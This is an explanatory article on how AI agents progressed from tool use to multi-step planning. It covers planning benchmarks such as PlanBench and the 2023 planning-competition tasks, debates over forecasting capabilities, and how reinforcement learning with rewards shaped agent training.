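# From tool use to multi-step planning in AI agents: can the next capability be predicted?

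## What separates using tools from planning, and what would it mean to predict the next step?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through outside software, reads the results and decides what to do next. In the early 2020s, language models mostly continued text and answered questions. From about 2022, researchers connected them to search engines, calculators and code interpreters, and by 2026 agents could take on multi-step jobs, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program, with limited human oversight. Researchers disagree about how well anyone understands that change, and about whether a developer or a government could predict which ability will come next and when.

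### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. A file that does not fit in the window can affect the next token only if the model learned something about it in training.

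A model can use its own output as working notes because each new token is added to its input. Researchers call the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or next action a "chain of thought". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning text answered "sugar cube", while one with it considered pencils, coffee beans and candles before settling on the coffee bean.

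Tool use means calling outside software and using what it returns. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness (the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and prompts) carries it out and adds the result to the context window. If the harness then keeps running the model on the updated text, this process is called an agent loop.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave this loop an early and influential form. At each step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ based on its context, which is the whole history so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). *ReAct* expands the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the whole of language. An action from L, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it joins the context and so affects every later choice. A thought can split a goal into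 parts, record which parts are finished, or replace a plan that is failing.

The test most relevant to planning was ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent must find and use objects in a simulated house, sometimes over more than 50 steps. Yao and colleagues gave a fixed model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, two worked examples per prompt that included thoughts as well as actions. With the best of six prompts, it finished 71% of 134 unfamiliar games. With the thoughts deleted from the same examples, it finished 45% at best and often lost track of what it had already done. The agent could still get stuck when it used thoughts. In a separate test on questions that require several look-ups, 47% of the failures the researchers sampled were reasoning errors, which often involved the agent repeating its previous thought and action.

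It is less certain than those scores suggest that the thoughts caused the agent's success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced success in ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test task, and found that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt it. That is a serious objection to reading the 2022 result as evidence of planning. The objection doesn't apply to the loop itself, which agents in 2026 still use in its basic form.

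### One failing test, handled three ways

Suppose a billing program has a test that expects an invoice total of 20.15, and the program returns 20.14. A model makes a single tool call to run the test, receives the error message and replies that a rounding step in the invoice file looks wrong. It has used a tool sensibly, but a person has to do everything that follows.

Suppose a programmer writes a fixed script of calls: run the test, open the file named in the error message, ask the model for a correction, apply it, and run the test again. This is several steps of tool use, and it is enough to fix many faults. But the programmer chose the order, guessing that the fault would be in the named file. Here the fault is instead in a shared helper file that does the rounding for invoices, refunds and tax reports. The model's correction adds a cent to invoices, so the one test passes and the script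 stops with refunds still a cent short.

A planning agent may well begin with the same wrong guess. After the edit it runs all the tests, and two invoice tests that used to pass now fail. It undoes the edit, traces the calculation back to the shared helper, and lists every file that depends on the helper before changing it, because the change will also affect refunds and taxes. Then it runs all the tests again. The agent listed the dependent files to prepare for a later edit, and it changed the rest of its plan because of the failed tests.

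*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in which order, to reach a goal. For agents, it is useful to include how they respond to failure. Multi-step planning then means choosing an ordered series of actions because together they reach a goal, and revising the series when a step fails. An agent that tries one patch after another until the tests pass does not meet this definition, even though it may finish the job. A score that counts only finished jobs can't distinguish this agent from one that plans.

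For that reason, *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades plans separately from their execution. In one setting, a model had to write out the complete plan and all its tool calls before acting. In another, it saw a partly completed job, including the results the tools had returned, and had to supply only the next one to three actions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced a correct plan 19.5% of the time in the first setting and a correct continuation 57.6% of the time in the second. The later GPT-5 scored 74.5% and 77.4%. The exact gaps are uncertain because the two settings used different tasks and another language model did the grading, but complete plans were also harder in a matched comparison on 300 samples. Much of what looked like planning in GPT-4o was probably competent step-by-step reaction to feedback. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools,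 the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its accuracy in choosing next steps fell by less than seven percentage points.

Latent planning takes place inside a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, and may never appear in the text. Hanna and Ameisen require that the model hold an internal representation of a later word or idea, and that this representation cause the model both to produce that word and to prepare the text leading up to it. Their example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a" for the right reason, the model must already represent "accountant" in some form. Being able to read a future word from the activations is not enough to show planning, because the next numbers are also highly readable when a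 model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 without a plan. Latent planning may reach only one word ahead, so evidence for it is little help in judging whether an agent can organise a day's work on a code repository.

Lastly, a world model is an internal model that predicts how an action will change the environment. The billing agent relies on something like a world model if it predicts, before running any test, that changing the helper will alter the tax reports. It could instead make the change and see what breaks. That carries little risk in a code repository with an undo command, but much more when the action is making a payment or deleting a database.

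### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Researchers disagree about whether some capability transitions, in which models go from being unable to do a task to being able to do it, are poorly understood. Much of the argument goes back to a paper from the AI company Anthropic, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which describes two facts that seem to conflict.

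One kind of prediction concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls smoothly as developers increase computation, data and model size in the right proportions. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude, so a developer can estimate before training what loss a model will reach with a given budget. Ganguli and colleagues thought this was a large part of why developers rushed to build larger models, because it made the investment less risky.

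Particular abilities did not improve as smoothly as overall performance. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion managed 8%, and the one with 175 billion managed 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing earns 25%, the small versions of DeepMind's Gopher stayed under 30% and the full model of 280 billion parameters reached 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather and seasons, since a forecaster can be confident about the average for July and still be wrong about a particular day. Any single task covers a tiny part of what a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. They wrote of such jumps that "It is not clear when or why this happens."

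The addition figures are weaker evidence of a sudden jump than they look, because the last two models in the series differ in size by a factor of more than thirteen, with none in between. Researchers still disagree about whether such "emergent abilities" are real jumps or products of all-or-nothing scoring, as the short account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows.

Four years later, both sides still have defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, and that experts disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) instead emphasizes that capability has improved predictably with computation and data for six years, and that abilities missing from one generation of models have appeared in the next. It adds that this holds whether or not the abilities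 arrive suddenly. These statements are compatible, and the safety report grants that overall performance can improve steadily. The disagreement is over how much steady overall improvement reveals about specific abilities. This matters a good deal to a hospital or a cyber-defence agency, because each depends on particular abilities.

### Four things a forecaster might predict

"Predicting the next step" can mean at least four different things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

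A forecaster may predict only the overall trend, usually with one of two measures. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, uses the time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on 41 benchmarks into one measure of general capability. A trend forecast succeeds if new models land near the extended line, even if nobody predicted a specific new ability. It does need a measure that still works, and in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

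A narrower task is to predict the next model's score on a known test, and the ECI can be used for this. The statistical method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale, and Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. A forecaster can extrapolate the index to the next model and read its expected score off the curve. A small error in the index becomes a large error in the score where the curve is steep, which is where models go from failing a test to passing it.

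Predicting when a model will cross a capability threshold is harder still. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that is meant to trigger consequences such as stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. If time horizons double every D months, the time needed to get from a horizon H to a threshold T is D × log₂(T/H). For 2025 systems, the safety report gives a horizon of 30 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of about seven months. A threshold of 40 hours, one working week, would then be 6.3 doublings, or about 44 months, away. With a doubling time of five months, it would be about 32 months away. Two forecasters who agree that growth is exponential but differ modestly about the rate could therefore give dates a year apart. Most thresholds that matter for safety also aren't defined in hours, so someone has to judge when a model has met them.

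Forecasters have no trend line for an ability that nobody has tested, so they can at most say that surprises are likely and perhaps in which areas. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a model accepts any input, so whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody happens to ask. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for role-play; players found that with the right inputs it would discuss any topic. Better elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance, can also improve results after training is over. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its mathematics without any further training.

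### Forecasts without explanations, and explanations without dates

A forecast can also succeed without an explanation. Someone who knew nothing about how chips are made could have extended Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years, and been roughly right for five decades. Time horizons have so far been similar. METR (2026) reported in January that the time horizons of models released during 2025 had increased at a rate consistent with the earlier trend. The method does not explain why the growth should be exponential, so it cannot be used to predict when the trend will break.

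Researchers can also know what causes an ability to appear without being able to predict when it will. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traced the arrival of an ability to the point in training when the model learns which few earlier tokens to draw on for the task. Copying the learned pattern into an earlier snapshot of the same model could make the ability appear sooner, which is evidence that the pattern causes the ability. But the moment at which a model learned the pattern varied with the random numbers used to start its training. Larger models acquired abilities more often and earlier, so a forecaster can estimate the odds of an ability appearing, but not when it will appear in a particular training run.

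## How well do language models plan, and how quickly did they learn to?

In early 2024 the best language models failed at planning problems with five blocks. Two years later a language model solved slightly more problems on a hard planning test than the best program written for that purpose. Both results come from classical planning, a field of AI research in which every rule is explicit and a program can check the answer.

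### A planning problem with four blocks

A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a list of possible actions and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action a has preconditions, prec(a), which must be true before the action is allowed, and effects, which add some facts, add(a), and delete others, del(a). In state s, action a is allowed if prec(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the new state s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is valid if each action is allowed in the state produced by the actions before it and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

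*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo et al., 2022) gives an example from Blocksworld, in which a single hand stacks coloured blocks. The hand can hold only one block at a time, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In the example, a red block is on a blue one and a yellow block is on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on top of the red one.

| Action | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
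|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange, nothing is on yellow, the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow, nothing is on orange |
| Put yellow on the table | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table, nothing is on it, the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange, nothing is on red | Orange is on red, the hand is empty |

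The hand can't start with the orange block, because the yellow block is on it. After the first action, the rules would allow it to stack yellow on red, but that would cover red, where orange has to go. Planning is hard because an action that is allowed and looks sensible can get in the way of a later one.

OpenAI's GPT-4 solved this problem in six actions, including an unnecessary move of red off blue. A validator, the program that checks each action's preconditions in turn and then the goal, still accepts that plan. Researchers call the task satisficing planning when any valid plan counts and optimal planning when only the shortest one does.

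### What happened when researchers changed the words

PlanBench's main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 34.3% of them, and its predecessor InstructGPT-3 for 6.8%. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave the models a series of actions and asked how the blocks would be arranged afterwards. GPT-4 got only 31.8% right, even though this task requires tracking the effects of given actions rather than finding a plan.

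In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) also tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld problems after replacing the names of the actions, objects and facts with either misleading words or random strings of letters and digits. The new names don't affect a conventional planning program, because the logic of each problem stays the same. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 produced 206 correct plans out of 600 in the original wording, 26 with misleading words and 12 with random strings. Without the example, the last two numbers were 1 and 0. GPT-3 solved only about 20% of the problems in the original wording, even after further training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems.

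*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 reached 10% when the prompt included a full translation of the odd vocabulary back to ordinary blocks. If GPT-4 had understood the problem and merely failed to decode the vocabulary, the translation should have helped. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar wording for most of its successes.

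Progress on the ordinary problems did not carry over to the version disguised with misleading words. By September 2024, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no conventional language model solved even 5% of the disguised ones.

That month OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes a long private chain of thought before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings, where earlier models had scored zero. On 110 larger problems in the ordinary wording, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost $42.12, against $0.65 for GPT-4o. The conventional planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost.

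Conventional planners still performed much better than language models in mid-2025. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a conventional planner, on problems from several domains. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, solved 63.4% of the problems.

### 360 new problems

The strongest evidence that this has changed comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), whose 2026 version includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and the delivery problem Transport. The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each domain so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. Many of the tasks are much larger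 than anything in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received the formal description of the domain and the task, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools, so it could not run a planner or write a program to search for the answer. An independent validator checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the whole test with every name replaced by a random string.

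| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

The drop in performance that PlanBench documented has almost disappeared in the strongest model. GPT-4 lost more than nine-tenths of its correct plans when random strings replaced the names. GPT-5 lost about a quarter and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6%, although Gemini generated much more reasoning text to do so and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens.

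The claim that Gemini has overtaken conventional planners is weaker. Its 11-task lead over Scorpion Maidu comes from two domains with repetitive solutions, Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts). Gemini solved 89 of the 90 tasks in these domains, and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. Across the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156, and the other two conventional planners tested also solved more than Gemini. In Rovers, where vehicles gather and transmit data, Gemini solved 16 tasks, while the weakest of the three conventional planners solved 28. Gemini can fairly be called competitive with conventional planners overall, but whether it is better depends on the choice of domains.

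Corrêa and colleagues also checked whether Gemini's reasoning text showed that it had recognised the domains behind the random strings. The text consistently named the domain in four cases (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport), for instance by identifying Sokoban from the structure of a task, but never in the other four. If recognition explained the high scores, Gemini should have done much worse in the four domains it never named. It lost only 7 of 141 solved tasks there, and a net 7 of 104 in the four it did name. The check relies on what Gemini wrote, so it can't rule out that the model used familiar patterns without naming them.

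Computing requirements and plan length also limit the practical value of the result. Conventional planners usually solve a task within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the language models use orders of magnitude more energy. The test also doesn't measure whether a planner can find the shortest plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which is valid but usually takes more moves than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task demands the shortest plan.

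### Do language models plan by themselves?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and a co-author of the PlanBench papers, concluded from the early failures that language models can neither make plans nor check them by themselves. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and attributes the models' apparent plans to approximate retrieval of text they have seen.

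One of their reasons is that a language model takes the same time to produce each token, while hard problems need more work than easy ones, so a model that answers at once can't be working the answer out. They suggested that so many people believed otherwise because a model asked for, say, a wedding plan gives a sensible list of things to do, and nobody checks whether one item makes another impossible. The model can list useful actions, but that doesn't mean it can arrange them so that they don't interfere with each other. In other studies, a person did part of the planning by pointing out errors until the plan worked.

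Checking was no easier for the models than planning. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 did worse when it checked its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model generates a plan, outside programs test it and report any faults, and the model tries again until a plan passes every test. On part of the Blocksworld set, LLM-Modulo reached 82% with ordinary language models.

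Corrêa and colleagues' results contradict the 2024 paper's central claim. Models with no tools or outside feedback produced valid plans, some more than 200 steps long, for hundreds of new problems. A validator checked the plans but never told a model what to fix. The 2024 paper also held that the choice of language model made little difference, which is plainly no longer true. Its argument about computation still holds for a single token, but a reasoning model can generate tens of thousands of tokens for one problem, and Gemini used more for problems that were harder for it.

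Other parts of the case still hold. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without a validator a user would have no guarantee that any particular plan was sound. The experiment also did not test whether models can reliably check plans. The lack of a guarantee may not matter much for a warehouse that can tolerate an occasional failed delivery, but nobody should run a chemical plant on an unchecked plan.

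Kambhampati's group explains reasoning models in a way that still gives the outside verifier a role. According to *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), developers let a model produce many attempts at problems with checkable answers, have a program check the answers, and adjust the model so that successful attempts become more likely. On this view, training builds the verifier's signal into the model's parameters. The group's earlier paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), described o1 as a much better but still fallible source of candidate plans for the LLM-Modulo loop.

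This probably explains where the ability came from, but it doesn't show that the trained model isn't planning, because the model solves new problems without the verifier. The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves has become the much weaker claim that they learned to plan with the help of verifiers. The weaker claim is more useful to a forecaster, though, because it implies that planning should improve fastest where programs can check the answers, and more slowly for tasks like organising a political campaign.

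Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a model's reasoning text can be wrong or irrelevant even when its answer is right, because developers usually reward the final answer and not the steps before it. If they are correct, Gemini's failure to name Rovers in its reasoning text is weak evidence that it did not recognise the domain.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made a related case by testing reasoning models on four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. The puzzles included Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds solved none. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models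 began to write less reasoning text, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent this failure.

Alex Lawsen replied to the Apple group within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Moving a tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767, and a model that must write out every move can reach its output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the Apple group had counted models as failing when they didn't solve them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one.

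The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. The objection about space applies to the largest towers, but it doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning text when they had room for more. The program is also poor evidence of planning, because the solution to the Tower of Hanoi appears in many programming textbooks.

Later results weaken the Apple group's conclusion, but the sudden drops in accuracy behind it still occur. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Miconic, a domain about lifts, which is longer than the 1,023 moves for a ten-disk tower. Length alone therefore no longer stops a model, though long Miconic plans need little foresight because a lift can serve its passengers more or less one after another. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found similar drops when models had to find connections in graphs or plan proofs. In proof planning, accuracy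 sometimes stayed above zero only because a random choice among two or four branches is sometimes correct.

Conventional planners also break down on large problems. Scorpion Maidu, one such planner, failed on 126 of the 360 tasks within its time and memory limits. But a conventional planner that runs out of time returns nothing, while a language model may return a plan that looks finished and doesn't work.

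### Recognising that there is no plan

A planning system must sometimes conclude that no plan exists, for example when a security team wants to check that no series of steps would let an attacker into its network. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54. Corrêa and colleagues count valid plans, so their score can't show whether newer models have become better at recognizing impossible problems.

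Agents that use tools also need to recognize when a task can't be solved. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun et al., 2026) includes 400 tasks made unsolvable by adding contradictory conditions, leaving out information, or removing a necessary tool or image. GPT-5 correctly refused 80% of the tasks with contradictions and 75% of those with a missing tool, but only 40% of those with missing information, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. On solvable tasks, GPT-5 produced correct complete plans almost four times as often as GPT-4o. An agent can therefore become much better at planning while barely improving at noticing when it lacks the information to plan.

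The remaining mistakes in GPT-5's complete plans also differ from those that Blocksworld tests for. The language model that graded the plans marked 16.4% as violating an instruction or constraint and 6.3% as containing a logical error, such as a missing prerequisite. For GPT-4o, the figures were 43.7% and 36.4%. To test whether better plans lead to better results, Sun and colleagues had three models revise their plans before carrying out 400 tasks in two simulated tool environments. The revised plans improved the outcomes.

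These abilities may improve at different rates because they depend on different underlying abilities. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,040 questions about planning problems and examined how many separate abilities would best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. They preferred an explanation with two abilities. The first is working out which actions are allowed now and what each would change. The second is seeing the structure of the whole problem, such as whether a goal is reachable or which facts must become true at some point in every possible plan.

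The statistical model gives the probability of a correct answer as the product of two factors, one for each ability, σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A model with a 90% chance on the first factor and a 20% chance on the second would answer 18% of such questions correctly, and raising the first chance to 100% would increase that only to 20%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, but the second hardly changed.

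The evidence for exactly two abilities is decent but not overwhelming. On answers held back from the analysis, the two-ability model predicted 86.1% correctly, compared with 84.7% for a single-ability model. Huang and colleagues tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the weakness may not extend to GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it does, a forecaster who extrapolates an average planning score will be too optimistic about tasks that depend on the slower ability.

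### Could anyone have predicted the rise from 20 to 205?

On the new tasks, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 0, GPT-4.1 scored 20 and GPT-5 scored 205. A straight line through the first two scores, with one step per model, predicts 40 for GPT-5. A constant growth rate can't be fitted because the first score is 0. With random strings, both earlier models scored 0 and GPT-5 scored 152, so the earlier scores gave no sign of the increase. The scoring may explain some of the suddenness, because a plan with one wrong step out of a hundred counts as a complete failure.

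PlanBench scores up to the summer of 2024 would also have misled a forecaster. Models had improved steadily on problems in ordinary wording but almost not at all on the disguised version. The benchmark's creators, who had retested new models for two years, called the progress surprisingly slow. A forecaster could reasonably have expected the next model to fail on the disguised version as well, but o1-preview solved more than half of the problems with misleading words.

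DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, three months before GPT-4.1 came out, and R1 solves 157 of the new tasks, 93 of them with random strings. The jump from 20 to 205 looks so abrupt partly because GPT-5 was a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 was not. Corrêa and colleagues think that training for reasoning is the likely cause. Someone who had tested R1 and knew that OpenAI would train its next main model in a similar way could have forecast a score well above 100, but the earlier GPT scores alone would not have been enough.

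GPT-4.1 solved at least two tasks in each of five domains and none in the other three, Floortile, Rovers and Sokoban. GPT-5 also did best in those five domains, solving between 21 and 45 tasks in each, compared with 10 to 15 in each of the other three. GPT-4.1's counts are tiny, so the match could be partly luck. Still, a forecaster could have used them to guess where the next model would do well, but not how large the improvement would be or that it was only four months away.

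## Which changes in training turned tool users into planners?

Early tool-using models learned from examples of when to call a tool. From 2024, developers increasingly let models attempt a task and rewarded them for finishing it. Corrêa and colleagues think this kind of training probably caused the sharp rise in planning scores. Other evidence supports this view, but researchers still disagree about what the training does to a model.

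### From examples to rewards

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. The researchers trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions in the same browser. It was trained to predict each person's next command, and so learned when to search, follow a link, quote a passage, or stop and write the answer. A second model, trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, then picked the best of up to 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded outputs more likely, added little when the second model was already picking the best of many attempts.

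*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) needed only a few demonstrations per tool. A model inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, and software ran them. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict, lowering the loss by more than a fixed threshold. For example, a calculator call just before "29%" meets that condition in a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, had passed a test. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the calls they had kept. Because the method judged each call separately, the training text contained no chains in which one tool's result became the next tool's input.

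In the spring of 2023, programmers tried to make GPT-4 plan by changing the software around the model instead of by changing its training. AutoGPT, an open-source program, ran GPT-4 in a loop and asked it to set its own subgoals, but users found that it often repeated the same step without making progress. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people.

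Reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, released from September 2024 onward, were trained with large-scale RL on problems with checkable answers. Developers then applied the same idea to environments where a model acts, sees the result and acts again. Surge AI, a company that builds such environments, describes one that simulates an online shop for computer parts, with customers, orders, support tickets and the tools to search them. One task was to find every customer whose order for a recalled product was fulfilled, paid or pending. GPT-4o found the product but then searched only the fulfilled orders.

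Another task in the shop required a change of plan. A search for the brand "Vortex Labs" returned nothing because the database spelled the name as one word. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the shop did not carry the products, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches. These anecdotes come from a company with an interest in selling environments, and we can't conclude from them that training in environments caused the difference.

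### One update, step by step

In this example, the model makes eight separate attempts to repair the rounding fault in the billing program, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the attempts differ. Software runs the tests after each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Two attempts succeed.

The training program now compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for GRPO, a common algorithm. The advantage of attempt i is Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where rᵢ is its reward. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58.

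The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how much any one token's probability can contribute to a change at once. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

When RL compares eight attempts at the same task, the model learns nothing if all eight fail or all eight succeed, because every advantage is zero. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer, therefore trained on only the 74 of 172 available tasks that its model solved in more than 10% and fewer than 90% of attempts. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts include a success. This kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which is one reason to doubt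 that it creates new abilities.

### One reward for forty actions

Agents usually receive no reward until the task ends, as *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes. Suppose a successful repair took 40 actions and began with a wrong guess about the invoice file. The update makes the wrong guess more likely along with the later correction. A failed attempt may contain 39 sensible actions and one careless edit, and the update makes all 40 less likely. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Over many attempts, the careless edit will appear more often in failures than in successes, so the model can still learn to avoid it. But longer tasks contain more actions that could have affected the result, and each attempt costs more to run.

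Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess puzzles with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct. After RL, the models considered more alternative moves and chose better among them, but they looked hardly any further ahead and still struggled with lines longer than five moves. The researchers did not test whether rewarding only fully correct solutions caused this, but the result suggests that a higher success rate does not always come from deeper planning.

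Training can reward each step instead of only the final result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tried this in FrozenLake, a small grid game in which a program can calculate the exact value of each move. Rewards based on those values helped, especially when the agent had few turns. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, no such calculation exists, and methods that estimate credit for each step did about as well as a single final reward. Most real work is like BFCL, in that a programmer can check whether the invoice tests pass but can't calculate the value of opening a particular file.

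### Does RL create ability or make it reliable?

If a model solves 30% of problems before RL and 60% after, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. To separate these possibilities, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1%, this is 1% for one attempt and 72% for 128 attempts. Testing with a large k therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt usually misses.

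Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models across several open model families in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but on the mathematics tests the base models caught up and overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these tests, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues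 concluded that RL made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

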